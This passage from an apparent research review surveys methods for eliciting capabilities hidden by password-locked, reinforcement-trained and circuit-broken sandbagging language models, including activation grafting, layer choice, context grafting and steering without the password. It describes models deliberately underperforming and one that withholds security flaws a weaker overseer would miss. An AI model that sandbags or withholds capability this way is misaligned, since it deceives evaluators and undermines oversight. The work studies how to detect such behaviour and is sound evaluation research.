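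Under this rule, a single edit may not be enough to open some locks. If the last layer that writes the signal comes after the first layer that commits to an answer, there is no point in the stream after all the writes and before any commitment. The experimenter may then need to edit the stream before each layer that commits to an answer. A single layer may also write the signal and commit to the answer in the same step, in which case no edit between layers can separate the two.

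Some independent evidence suggests that models commit to an answer partway through their layers. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) reports that in ordinary, unlocked models the ranking of the answer letters settles at a fixed layer (layer 25 in one Qwen model). *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a more gradual process, in which the answer's probability starts near chance, rises through the middle layers and often jumps near the end, though this pattern isn't universal. The causal model works best if the commitment is sudden, which may not be the case in every language model.

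### Estimating the two layers

Tan and colleagues estimate which layer makes the last write by measuring how strongly each layer writes along the contrast direction in an unedited locked run. They use the layer with the strongest write, called the write peak, as their estimate. This is approximate because weaker writes may follow the strongest one.

To estimate the first commit, they look for the layer where the complement begins to reflect the answer. They compare the model's activations on pairs of questions, using only the complement:

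ratio = average distance between questions given the same letter / average distance between questions given different letters

A ratio near 1 means the complement doesn't yet reflect the answer, and a lower ratio means questions with the same answer letter have moved closer together. For example, using invented numbers, distances of 45 and 50 at one layer give a ratio of 0.9, and distances of 30 and 50 at the next give 0.6. If this drop of 0.3 is the largest between any two neighbouring layers, the estimated commit is there.

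The method doesn't work if a locked model answers every question with the same letter, because there are no pairs with different letters. This happened in 10 of the 33 models, all of them locked by reinforcement learning. For these, Tan and colleagues calculated the ratio from the unlocked condition instead, which assumes that the model commits to an answer at about the same depth in both conditions.

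### One graft at one layer

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Tan and colleagues locked each model once with an instruction to answer wrongly, five times by fine-tuning with a password, and five times by reinforcement learning with an evaluation cue. They counted a graft as successful if it recovered at least 70% of the gap on 100 new questions. The table gives the median recovery and the number of successes. It leaves out the circuit-broken locks, on which no single-layer graft worked.

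| Lock | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer wrongly | 0.90 (1 of 1) | 0.92 (1 of 1) | 0.85 (1 of 1) |
| Fine-tuned password lock | 0.92 (4 of 5) | 1.00 (5 of 5) | 0.85 (3 of 5) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.93 (4 of 5) | 0.99 (5 of 5) | 0.96 (4 of 5) |

The median over all 33 models was 0.96. Grafting succeeded on 12 of the 15 fine-tuned password locks, the type most relevant to the dispute over steering.

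The choice of layer matters much more in some models than in others. Tan and colleagues tried steering at every layer in the upper two thirds of each network. On the fine-tuned locks, steering at a single layer was good enough for about 60% of those layers in Llama, 37% in Qwen and only 5% in Mistral. One Llama lock opened with steering at any of 19 layers, while one Mistral lock opened only at layer 30 of 32.

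### How well do the estimates predict the right layer?

The write peak is a good guide to the best layer for grafting. Across the 33 models, it correlated at 0.84 with the layer where grafting worked best, and in the median model the best layer was one layer after the peak. The correlation falls to about 0.52 without the six models that have very late write peaks, although some fall is expected when the range of layers is narrower. Tan and colleagues' full results allow a more practical test. A graft at the write peak would have recovered at least 70% of the gap in 27 of the 28 models that any single graft could unlock.

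This is encouraging because, in earlier research that Tan and colleagues cite, the layers where a behaviour appeared to be located did not predict where changing the weights would succeed.

The full window rule does much worse. In one Llama lock, the writes peak at layer 15 and the estimated commit is at layer 22, so grafts should work from 15 to 22. They worked from 11 to 19. In 15 of the 28 models that opened, some graft worked before the write peak, and in 13 some graft worked after the estimated commit. The estimates also don't predict which locks will resist. All five models that resisted had a predicted window, and five of the models that opened had none. With these estimates, the window rule correctly predicted whether grafting would work in 23 of the 33 models. Predicting that it would work in every model would have been right for 28.

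Some of these errors probably come from the estimates rather than the causal model. If the answer forms gradually, the largest drop in the ratio may not mark the first commit. The successes before the write peak are harder to explain, because by definition at least one strong write came afterwards. Later layers may read the coordinate before adding to it, so an early graft would also change what they write. The causal model allows for this, since its layers read the whole residual stream, but the simple window rule does not account for it.

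### The five locks that resisted

The search found a suitable layer in all 28 models that had one. In the five failures, no single layer recovered 70% of the gap, so the search was not to blame. The table shows the estimates for these five and how much they recovered when Tan and colleagues grafted every layer they had tried.

| Lock | Write peak | Estimated commit | Recovery, one layer | Recovery, all layers |
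|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 24 | 24 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 9 | 19 | −0.02 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B, reinforcement learning | 16 | 16 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned (first) | 12 | 16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned (second) | 10 | 19 | 0.02 | 0.47 |

In the Qwen model locked by reinforcement learning, for example, the writes come too late. They peak at layer 24 and continue through layer 26, but the model begins to commit to an answer around layer 24. Later writes therefore undo an early graft, and a late graft comes after the model has begun to commit. Grafting five layers raised recovery to 0.76 and grafting all layers raised it to 0.95, as expected if the edit has to be repeated before each commit.

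In the first fine-tuned Mistral lock, writing and committing seem to be spread over the same layers. The ratio falls gradually from 0.9 to 0.5 over fifteen layers, and the writes continue throughout. If so, each of these layers adds a little of the signal and a little of the answer, and a graft can't separate them at any point. Even grafting every layer recovered only 0.16. Nobody trained the lock to have this structure, and three other Mistral locks made with the same recipe opened with one graft.

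The fine-tuned Qwen lock is more puzzling. Its estimates predict a window of eleven layers, but no single graft worked.

Grafting a single layer along a different direction can open some locks that resist grafting along the contrast direction. For the Mistral and Qwen locks in *Activation Flow* that the usual graft could not open, Tan and colleagues calculated a new direction from 40 correct answers. Grafting one layer along this new direction raised accuracy to 0.72 on the Mistral lock and 0.82 on the Qwen lock. The Mistral lock seems to be the first in the table, since it comes from the same set and has almost the same accuracies.

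If so, the overlap between writes and commits doesn't rule out every single-layer edit. The new direction is nearly at right angles to the contrast direction, so it mainly changes the complement, which holds the committed answer according to the causal model. It may therefore reverse the commit rather than prevent it, although the researchers haven't tested this. If an evaluator tries every layer and steering still fails, the direction may be wrong.

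Choosing the right layer isn't enough for other kinds of edit either. When Niyigaba and colleagues switched off attention heads in models told to sandbag, the effect depended on which heads they chose within a layer as well as on the layer. They compared each selection with 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. Switching off the selected heads recovered more performance than the average random set in every comparison, across four models and four ways of grouping the heads.

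### Using the same layer on new questions

An evaluator may have to choose the layer using one set of questions and then steer at that layer on another. When Tan and colleagues moved their grafts unchanged from ARC-Easy to OpenBookQA, the number of successes fell from 28 to 25.

The three new failures were the instructed Qwen and Llama models and one Mistral model locked by reinforcement learning. One of them missed the 70% threshold by less than half a percentage point. In all three, steering with the same direction at another layer recovered at least 84% of the gap on OpenBookQA, so the choice of layer caused the failures.

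The range of suitable layers usually shrank on the second question set but stayed in roughly the same place. Among the 28 models that steering had unlocked on ARC-Easy, the median number of suitable layers fell from 6.5 to 5. The best layer was the same on both question sets in 12 models and moved by a median of one layer in the other 16. A layer near the middle of the suitable range should therefore transfer better than one at its edge.

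Both datasets contain short multiple-choice science questions, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer. For other behaviours in ordinary models, the best layer can vary a lot. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that the best layer for steering refusal was 20 in a Qwen model, 10 in a Llama model and 8 in a Mistral model. In the same Qwen model, the best layer for toxicity was 10. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume a layer that works for one behaviour or model will work for another.

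### Choosing several layers

Le and colleagues tested how much their layer search contributes to grafting's success. They kept the contrast directions fixed and changed only the layers they edited. They compared the five layers found by their search with five random layers, the five worst layers, and all of the network's middle and upper layers. The table gives the percentage of the gap recovered, averaged over two or three runs.

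| Model and lock | Chosen five | Random five | All layers | Worst five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, password | 97 ± 4 | 75 ± 13 | 75 ± 15 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B, password | 100 ± 1 | 74 ± 7 | 45 ± 24 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, password | 99 ± 1 | 82 ± 6 | 95 ± 5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction | 103 ± 2 | 81 ± 14 | 90 ± 4 | −40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction | 80 ± 6 | 35 ± 6 | 53 ± 8 | −1 |

The choice of layer matters, since the same directions recovered almost everything at the chosen layers and nothing at the worst ones in two of the three password locks. But random layers still recovered 74% to 82% on the password locks. This could be because many layers are good enough on their own. For example, if 7 of 22 layers work, five random picks will include at least one of them almost nine times in ten.

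Searching for layers to steer seems to matter more than which search method is used. Le and colleagues tried eight rules for selecting layers on three password-locked models, and seven of the rules recovered 90% to 101% of the performance gap in every model. Searching with only five pairs of runs produced a set of layers that overlapped with the usual set by only about 40% but worked equally well.

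Editing every layer avoids having to choose one but can damage the model. In the Llama-3-8B password lock, it recovered only 45%, less than editing random layers did. Le and colleagues say that too many grafts distort the model's computation. Each graft overwrites a coordinate and erases any other information it carried. The contrast directions at different layers are only partly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.21 to 0.41 in magnitude, so grafting about twenty layers erases information along several directions and probably does much more harm than a single graft.

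The damage from grafting every layer varies from lock to lock. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, it lowered recovery from about 1.0 to 0.44 and 0.57 in two Qwen password locks that grafting one layer had opened. But it recovered 87% to 99% on all five of their Llama-3-8B password locks, whereas Le and colleagues found 45% on the same underlying model. Neither paper explains the difference. Grafting every layer succeeded on 28 of Tan and colleagues' 33 models, the same number as grafting one layer, but the two methods failed on partly different models. An evaluator who tried both and kept the higher score would have succeeded on 30.

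A possible compromise is to edit a few neighbouring layers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a block of five because the effect of steering was spread over neighbouring layers. This might help when the right layer is uncertain, but not with a lock like the first Mistral one, where even editing all the layers failed.

### How much of steering's poor record could this explain?

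According to Le and colleagues, Hofstätter and colleagues chose their layers by hand in 2025. People often choose the middle layer, but steering there can fail completely. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) steered two ordinary models towards different named entities. Steering at the middle layer had no effect on either model, but steering at a layer chosen by a diagnostic test changed what both wrote. The test applies the model's output matrix to the activations at each layer to measure how easily the concept can be read there.

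In Tan and colleagues' tests on their fine-tuned password locks, steering at the middle layer, 16 of 32, worked on all five Llama locks but on none of the five Mistral locks. Three of the Mistral locks opened only at layers between 27 and 30. In Qwen, layer 14 of 28 worked on at least two of the five locks. A researcher who always edited the middle layer could therefore have wrongly concluded that steering works on Llama but not on Mistral.

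A bad layer could thus explain a complete failure on some models, and the locks that Hofstätter and colleagues released include two built on Mistral-7B. This explanation is weaker if they edited several layers, since editing five random layers recovered most of the gap in Le and colleagues' password locks. Le and colleagues don't say which layers the 2025 experiments used or how many, so the choice of layer is a plausible but unproven cause of the 2025 result.

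Even the best fixed layer may be wrong for some questions. *Where to Steer* (2026) describes training a predictor to choose a layer for each prompt. This might help on a password lock if the model reaches the commit at different depths for different questions. But it would need more training examples than a simple graft, which would reduce one of steering's advantages.

Fine-tuning doesn't require the experimenter to find the right layer. The LoRA adapters in Tan and colleagues' comparison change every layer, and training determines how much each one changes. Training can weaken the layers that write the signal, alter how later layers respond to it, or both, so it doesn't need a gap between the last write and the first commit. This may be why fine-tuning made progress on the Mistral lock, where the usual graft failed at every layer.

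Fine-tuning can also fail because of a poorly chosen setting. When Tan and colleagues trained their Mistral locks at the learning rate they used for the other models, the locked models gave the same letter for every question, and the researchers had to halve the rate. An evaluator can notice this sort of failure by looking at the answers, but may not be able to tell from them that a graft was made at the wrong layer.

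## Why does circuit breaking make a lock resist steering?

Unlike the five locks described above, a circuit-broken lock is deliberately trained to resist a single graft. Circuit breaking adds a second round of training to an ordinary password lock. This training disturbs the model's activations so thoroughly when the password is missing that moving them along one direction no longer restores the right answers.

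### What circuit breaking adds to a lock

Circuit breaking began as a safeguard against harmful output. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that training a model to refuse leaves intact the internal states that produce a harmful answer, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach them. They instead train the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the originals, while its activations on harmless text stay roughly the same. If the model then starts a harmful answer, it tends to produce nonsense or refuse.

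In one example with Llama-3-8B, the activations of the original and circuit-broken models on the same harmful text diverged sharply from layer 10, the first layer that the training targeted. An attack similar to steering, which adds or subtracts a direction associated with refusal, succeeded 91% of the time on the original Llama model and 9% on the circuit-broken one. This was an early sign that circuit breaking resists edits to activations, but it is a weaker test than grafting because the direction was related to refusal, not to the change that circuit breaking had made.

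Hofstätter and colleagues adapted circuit breaking to password locks in 2025. A missing password replaces harmful text as the trigger. With the password, training keeps the activations close to their original values. Without it, training pushes the whole activation at each of many middle layers away from its original value, until the two point in unrelated directions. Niyigaba and colleagues state as an assumption that this should make the lock more robust. The assumption doesn't hold for every method of recovering performance, since a prefill still worked on one of the two circuit-broken Mistral models they tested.

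### Why a fixed edit doesn't last

Circuit breaking pushes each activation away from its own original value, which differs from one question to the next. The contrast direction is an average over questions, so it captures only the part of the push that all questions share.

| Condition (invented numbers) | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| With the password | (9, 4) | (9, −4) |
| Without it, after circuit breaking | (4, −9) | (4, 9) |
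| Without it, after grafting | (9, −9) | (9, 9) |

Each activation in the second row is at right angles to the one above it. The average activation is (9, 0) with the password and (4, 0) without it, so the contrast direction is (1, 0), and grafting sets the first number to 9. The averages then match, but the second number, which distinguishes the two questions, still has the wrong sign for both.

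A richer edit could fix this by also multiplying the second number by −4/9, which would turn the activations back into (9, 4) and (9, −4). But the prompt still has no password, so the next layer can push them away again. The experimenter could wait until after the last layer that pushes, but by then the model has done much of its computation with the wrong values. Tan and colleagues argue that each of these layers both writes the signal to underperform and changes the answer, so the window rule leaves no layer where a graft would work.

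### What grafting recovered

Tan and colleagues built five circuit-broken locks on each of three models and searched them layer by layer, as they had with the other locks. No single graft reached 70% recovery on any of the 15 locks. The table gives the range across each model's five locks on ARC-Easy questions.

| Model | Accuracy without password | Accuracy with password | Recovery, one chosen layer | Recovery, all layers |
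|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 to 0.27 | 0.97 to 0.98 | −0.10 to 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.20 to 0.26 | 0.59 to 0.93 | −0.12 to 0.18 | −0.05 to 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.21 to 0.33 | 0.67 to 0.93 | −0.13 to 0.08 | −0.13 to 0.08 |

Grafting all layers (last column) resets the coordinate after each one, so at most one layer can undo the edit before the next reset. This recovered at most 9%. It should have recovered much more if the only problem were that later layers moved the coordinate back, so the damage to the rest of the activation must matter too.

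Circuit breaking also changed how the models fail without the password. Models with ordinary wrong-answer locks score far below chance, but most of the circuit-broken models score about as well as guessing, and six of the 15 gave the same letter for every question. This makes the locks harder to detect, because a score near chance (25%) looks like ignorance. It may also make the models harder to steer, because a circuit-broken model may not have worked out the answer.

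Le and colleagues obtained a similar result with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Grafting recovered 99% of the gap on the ordinary lock but −11% on the circuit-broken version, where it made the model slightly worse. Deactivation and a random direction also failed.

Such a failure is evidence about steering only if the model still has the capability. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) make this point about any locked model used as a test in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, since no method can elicit a capability that training has destroyed. Le and colleagues checked that their circuit-broken model was still capable. With the password, it scored within 0.04 of the original model, and removing the circuit-breaking adapter restored the ordinary lock. Two of Tan and colleagues' 15 locked models did lose much of their ability, but grafting failed equally on the other 13.

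### Edits with more freedom than a graft

A graft changes only one number per layer, so it might have failed just because one number is too few. Le and colleagues therefore tried fixed maps that can change an activation in many directions. They fitted one kind of map by finding the rotation that best aligns locked activations with unlocked ones, and another by regression, separately for each layer. They also trained a soft prompt, a set of input vectors that replaces words in the prompt and is the same for every question. None of these methods recovered more than 2% of the gap.

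The regression map fitted the activations well, reducing the reconstruction error to 0.14 overall and to 0.01 along the contrast direction, but the model still answered as badly as before. Le and colleagues conclude that matching the unlocked activations isn't enough, because the model applies the circuit breaking again every time it runs, and later layers undo what an earlier edit repaired.

Another possible explanation is that the map reproduces most of an activation but misses the small part that contains the answer, especially if the locked activation no longer contains it. The remaining error of 0.14 is consistent with this. Le and colleagues' checks don't rule it out, because they show that the model can compute the answer with the password or without circuit breaking, but not that it does so while locked. Researchers could test this by training a simple classifier to predict the correct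 letter from the locked activations. If the classifier succeeds, the answer is present and something downstream must be undoing the edit. If it fails at every layer, no map of those activations could have worked.

The soft prompt failed for a different reason. A working soft prompt must exist, because the vectors normally assigned to the password's tokens would unlock the model if placed where the password goes, but training didn't find them or anything equivalent. So the result doesn't show that every fixed intervention must fail, and Le and colleagues limit their claim to the ones they tested. They point out that attacks tailored to each input have broken circuit breakers used as a safeguard against harmful requests. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports that steering partly reversed training of this general kind in other models.

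### Fine-tuning fails here too

Le and colleagues report that fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap on the circuit-broken Qwen model, compared with 102% on the ordinary lock. This suggests that circuit breaking makes a lock resist fine-tuning as well as steering.

Le and colleagues report that only fine-tuning could elicit locked code-writing in the 2025 benchmark, which seems to conflict with their own result. But the two tests were quite different. Le and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice questions, which need far more fine-tuning examples than programs do. They don't say how much fine-tuning they did, so more examples might have recovered more. They also don't say whether the 2025 code result came from ordinary locks, circuit-broken ones or both, and if it came only from ordinary locks, the results don't conflict.

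The 19% probably isn't a general limit, since fine-tuning lifted one circuit-broken Mistral model well above guessing in Niyigaba and colleagues' tests. In Le and colleagues' own model, a small adapter added the circuit breaking, so an equally small adapter could cancel it. Fine-tuning failed because the training examples didn't lead it to that change to the weights.

Circuit breaking isn't designed to resist further training. Finke and colleagues instead use tamper-resistance training, which prepares a model for attempts to train the hidden behaviour out of it. Their model looks for security flaws in code and withholds the ones that a weaker overseer would miss. They consider it robust to prompting but only partly robust to training. They didn't test activation steering, so nobody knows whether a graft would work on it. A graft might work better than on a circuit-broken lock, because the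 model often identifies the flaw in its private reasoning before leaving it out of the answer, so the knowledge is present while the model withholds it.

### The right letter followed by nonsense

On the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues released, grafting recovered 89% of the gap by forced-choice scoring, but only 35% when the text also had to be coherent.

Checking the generated text only for the right answer did not reveal the problem. By that measure, Le and colleagues still found 94% to 99% recovery, but the steered model had a coherence score of 0.45, compared with about 1.0 when it had the password.

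Circuit breaking is meant to cause incoherent writing, and a scorer who looks only at the answer letter will miss it. The same grafting procedure left the text of the released models with ordinary password locks fully coherent, so the incoherence comes from the circuit breaking, not from grafting itself.

Which figure matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An 89% recovery is good evidence that the model has a piece of knowledge, whatever it writes after the answer letter. But the letter is almost irrelevant to whether the model could write a working program or plan an attack. Even 35% may overstate that ability, because a coherent answer to a multiple-choice question is much easier to produce than a coherent plan.

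The released model was much easier to steer than the ones built to imitate it. Grafting recovered 89% on the released model and −11% on Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken lock. Neither test required coherent text, so the scoring method doesn't explain the difference. The released model evidently still encoded the right letter in a form that a simple edit could recover. The two models differ in the underlying network, the questions and the details of training, any of which could be responsible. Circuit breaking therefore doesn't produce a fixed level of resistance to steering.

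### Context grafting

If each layer pushes the activation away because the password is missing, an experimenter could change the layers' inputs instead of correcting their outputs. Tan and colleagues do this with context grafting, which edits the model's attention.

In the attention part of every layer, each token produces a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. To update a token with query q, an attention head compares q with the key kⱼ of every token up to and including that one, and takes a weighted sum of their values zⱼ:

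output = Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. A token whose key closely matches the query gets a large weight. Information from the password reaches a question token only through the keys and values of the password's tokens.

Context grafting has three steps:

1. Run the model once on the password and the standard text that precedes it, and store the keys and values of the password's tokens at every layer. Tan and colleagues call this stored block the capsule.
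2. Run the model on a question without the password, but number the question's tokens as if the password came before them.
3. At every layer, let the question's tokens attend to the capsule as well as to the tokens that are actually there.

The same capsule works for every question. It contains no answers, and the experimenter doesn't change the weights or overwrite the residual stream.

Recovery was 1.00 on both ordinary and circuit-broken password locks in all three models. Tan and colleagues also prove that this has to happen. The model processes text from left to right, so the password's keys and values can't depend on the question after it, and the stored ones are identical to those in a normal run with the password. The proof then goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, each question token has the same activation in both runs because it is the same token. If the activations match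 before some layer, so do the queries, keys and values computed from them. The capsule supplies the password's keys and values, the only ones missing, so attention gives the same output in both runs and the activations still match after that layer. This holds through the last layer, so the two runs must predict the same answer.

In practice, rounding makes the two runs differ slightly, and their answers agreed on 98% to 100% of test questions. Both runs must also split the text into the same tokens, which could fail if the end of the password and the start of the question merged into one token. Tan and colleagues scored only the answer letter, but their proof also covers written answers, as long as the model always picks its most likely next token. The steered model should therefore write as coherently as it does with the password, unlike the grafted model above.

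Full recovery is therefore almost true by construction, because the model processes the prompt as if it contained the password, and circuit breaking trained it to leave the activations alone in that case. Anyone who can make the capsule could type the password instead, so context grafting is useful as a test of the explanation rather than as a way to defeat the lock. It shows that supplying the password's keys and values is enough to stop every layer from pushing the activation away, whereas editing the residual stream after each layer was not.

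### How loosely the lock checks the password

Capsules made from the wrong passwords "|DEPLOYMENT-0000|" and "|GALVANIZE-9137|" recovered close to 100% of the gap, about as much as the capsule made from the true password, "|DEPLOYMENT-7731|". Removing the vertical bars from the true password lowered recovery to between 60% and 70%. When Tan and colleagues stored only the first few tokens of the password, they recovered part of the gap, and storing more tokens recovered more.

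These results reflect the lock, not the grafting method, because the same proof shows that a capsule made from a wrong password has the same effect as typing that password before the question. The models must therefore accept any string of roughly the right form, whereas a conventional password check accepts only one exact string. The models respond more to the vertical bars than to the word or number between them.

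The training data probably explain this. Tan and colleagues included each question once with the password and once with nothing in its place, so the model never had to distinguish the true password from a similar string. A rule as crude as "answer correctly if the prompt starts with a code between vertical bars" would fit every example. Circuit breaking used the same two kinds of prompt, so it did not train the model to be stricter. Greenblatt and colleagues, by contrast, put decoy strings in most of the prompts they paired with weak answers. A lock trained with decoys that closely resemble the password would presumably reject "|GALVANIZE-9137|", though neither team tested this.

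## Can an evaluator steer a locked model without knowing the password?

An evaluator can't build an ordinary steering vector without the password or some other way of making the model perform well. The contrast direction and the target coordinate both come from unlocked runs, and someone who can produce unlocked runs could score those runs instead. Niyigaba and colleagues raise this objection and avoid using the password in their method. Others have tried to replace the password with unlocked runs on different questions, with another model's lock, or with correct answers. Correct answers have worked best so far, but fine-tuning can use them too.

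### Is the comparison with fine-tuning fair?

Le and colleagues say that grafting matches fine-tuning without training labels, but grafting uses runs unlocked with the password, which are a bigger advantage than labels. Fine-tuning needs no unlocked runs, because a person or another model can supply the correct answers even if nobody has ever seen the locked model do the task properly.

| Technique | What the evaluator must know or have | Access | Computing |
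|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | A suitable opening phrase | The prompt and the start of the answer | Ordinary runs |
| Few-shot prompting | A few correct answers | The prompt | Ordinary runs |
| Fine-tuning | Correct demonstrations | The weights | Training |
| Reinforcement learning | A way to grade answers | The weights | Many attempts, plus training |
| Reference grafting | The password, and worked solutions for code | The activations | Ordinary runs, including a search for layers |

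The comparison is therefore a fair test of whether changing a few coordinates can undo a lock, but it provides only weak evidence about which method an evaluator should use.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that getting a trustworthy unlocked reference is the hard part, and call it "the same obstacle every elicitation method faces". This understates fine-tuning's advantage, because the good answers it needs don't have to come from the model under test. For some dangerous tasks, though, nobody can supply those answers.

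### When a few unlocked runs are available

Grafting could still help an evaluator who has a few good runs but can't get more on the questions that matter. Suppose a model answers well in ordinary use but badly whenever it detects a test. The evaluator might have a few records of ordinary use but no way to ask about weapons without the question looking like a test. Le and colleagues suggest that a few elicited examples or a separate reference model could supply the reference in a real case.

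Five pairs of locked and unlocked runs were enough for full recovery on both Llama-3-8B and the Qwen2.5-1.5B lock described earlier. On the Qwen lock, two pairs recovered 97% of the gap on average.

These pairs were unusually clean, though. Each was the same question with and without one string, so little except the lock differed between the two runs. Records of ordinary use would also differ from test questions in subject, wording and length, and an evaluator would probably need many more of them to average out those differences.

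### Building the vector on a harmless task

An evaluator might be able to get unlocked runs on harmless questions and use them to steer the model on dangerous ones. Le and colleagues tested this with four question sets: ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA, and the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. For each pair of sets, they trained a lock on both, built the graft on one and tested it on the other. Average recovery was 98% in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 92% at 3 billion, 91% at 7 billion and 97% at 14 billion. This was about as good as building and testing the graft on the same set. A random direction recovered about 6%.

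Le and colleagues report that a handful of unlocked runs on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was enough to find a direction that recovered about 90% of the performance gap on WMDP, which includes questions relevant to biological weapons. They conclude that the direction encodes that the model is withholding something, regardless of the subject.

The averages include some near-total failures. In the 7-billion-parameter model, grafts built on cybersecurity questions and applied to OpenBookQA had a median recovery of 97%, but they recovered almost nothing for two of the five locks. The paper attributes these failures to the search for layers, which also caused some failures when the grafts were built and tested on the same question set.

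Grafting was less effective on a Llama-3-8B lock trained on all four sets at once. Recovery averaged 68% on the set used to build the graft and 71% on the others, so changing the questions again did not reduce average recovery.

All these experiments used models that underperformed on both sets of questions. If a model sandbags only on dangerous tasks, it processes harmless questions the same way whether or not it is locked, so subtracting one set of average activations from the other gives no useful direction. Oak, which underperforms only on hacking exercises, would pose this problem. This is probably also why fine-tuning Oak on a general reasoning task did not raise its hacking score. To get a useful direction from a safe task, an evaluator needs one on which the model also underperforms.

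### Borrowing a direction from another lock

An evaluator who doesn't know the password could also take the contrast direction from a different model. If the suspect model is a modified version of a public one, the evaluator could lock a copy of the public model with their own password, find the direction in that copy and apply it to the suspect model.

Le and colleagues moved steering directions between separately trained locks in models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and recovered 48% to 76% of the performance gap. They presumably moved each direction only between locks in the same underlying model, since these models have activation vectors of different dimensions. For a locked model that scores 0.02 without the password and 0.92 with it, this would give an accuracy of about 0.45 to 0.70. That is well above guessing, so an evaluator would learn that the model had hidden capability but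 would underestimate how much.

This is the most promising transfer result for an evaluator, but also one of the least detailed, as Le and colleagues give only the range. The locks also probably came from the same training recipe, and someone trying to hide a capability wouldn't tell the evaluator which recipe they had used.

How well steering works depends heavily on the kind of lock. The easiest way to get a steering direction, which anyone can use, is to contrast a model told to answer honestly with the same model told to answer wrongly. Le and colleagues applied directions built this way to fine-tuned password locks in four models from three families, and recovery was about zero. Directions taken from fine-tuned locks produced small, inconsistent recovery on prompted sandbagging. When the direction came from the same kind of lock it was applied to, recovery was 96% to 104%.

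Locks made by reinforcement learning have yet another direction. Its absolute cosine similarity with the fine-tuned direction was 0.17 to 0.26, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This overlap is several times what chance would produce, so the two kinds of lock may have something in common, although Le and colleagues call their directions nearly orthogonal. They don't report how much performance a graft recovers when moved from one kind of lock to the other.

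A model that sandbags because of its own goals might resemble one of these password-locked models or none of them, so if a borrowed steering direction fails, that is not evidence that the model lacks the capability.

The same limits apply when the direction is used for detection. An activation's coordinate along the direction can indicate whether the model is sandbagging on a given question. Le and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen sandbagging run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A direction built on ARC-Easy had an AUROC of about 1.0 on WMDP, compared with 0.25 to 0.82 for the model's confidence in its answer. When they applied the direction to another kind of lock, the average AUROC fell to 0.42, with individual runs ranging from 0 to 1.

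### The direction that recovered 28%

Le and colleagues also tried to estimate a direction without the password. In a Qwen2.5-1.5B model locked on both ARC and WMDP, they found the direction on ARC questions and grafted along it on WMDP. Over three runs, this recovered about 28% of the gap, compared with about 100% for a direction built with the password.

The paper says the method used neither the password nor any labels. But the steering direction was calculated from the gradient of log p(correct), the direction in which a small change to the last token's activation would most quickly raise the probability of the correct answer. This calculation requires knowing which answer is correct. Most plausibly, the method used the correct answers to the ARC questions but none for the dangerous WMDP questions. If so, it needs some labels, but not the password or the WMDP answers.

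The 28% recovery is also weak evidence that the edit elicited knowledge, because guessing alone can produce about that much on a wrong-answer lock. Le and colleagues don't give the accuracies for this lock. They report that the direction did better than both a random direction and a random direction "calibrated" for comparison, which suggests that it did more than scramble the answers. They don't give the controls' scores, so it is hard to know how much more.

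### Building a graft from correct answers

Correct answers are a much better substitute for the password than the 28% suggests. In *Activation Flow*, Tan and colleagues use them to construct the activations that a graft would normally copy from unlocked runs. They run the model with the password only to measure its unlocked performance.

The method starts with k multiple-choice questions whose answers the evaluator knows. For each question, the locked model gives a score (a logit) to each of the four answer letters. The researchers then set target scores, keeping the wrong letters' scores unchanged and raising or lowering the correct letter's score to 5 above the highest wrong one. For example, if the model gives A to D scores of 2, 6, 1 and 3 and the correct answer is D, the target for D is 11.

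They then look for one vector x that moves the scores towards their targets when added to the activations of all k questions at a chosen layer. They build it up in small steps. At each step they calculate the Jacobian J, a table showing how much each score would change if each entry of x changed slightly, and solve

J × (change in x) = (change wanted in the scores)

Forty questions with four scores each give 160 equations. In Qwen2.5-7B, x has 3,584 entries, so infinitely many changes to x would satisfy them. One version of the method uses the smallest change. Another uses only the five directions that affect the scores most, so it doesn't match the targets exactly.

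The version that missed its targets scored higher on new ARC-Easy questions in 16 of 18 combinations of model and number of examples. Tan and colleagues suggest that directions with little effect on the scores are specific to the questions used, so following them helps with those questions but not with others. This resembles overfitting in ordinary training.

Tests of the method covered six locked models, three with a password lock and three that had been told to answer wrongly. The table gives the average accuracy on new questions.

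| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Locked | 0.05 |
| Graft built from 40 correct answers | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning on 40 correct answers (LoRA) | 0.88 |
| Unlocked | 0.92 |

The graft closed about 92% of the average gap, slightly less than fine-tuning, which closed about 95%. This comparison is fairer than the one with a graft built using the password, because here neither method has the password and both have the same answer key.

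One correct answer was sometimes enough to reveal a hidden capability. When Qwen2.5-7B had been told to answer wrongly, a graft built from a single question in a single step raised its accuracy from 0.04 to 0.59. An evaluator who saw such a large jump could be fairly confident that the model had been underperforming, since one correct answer can't supply the answers to new questions.

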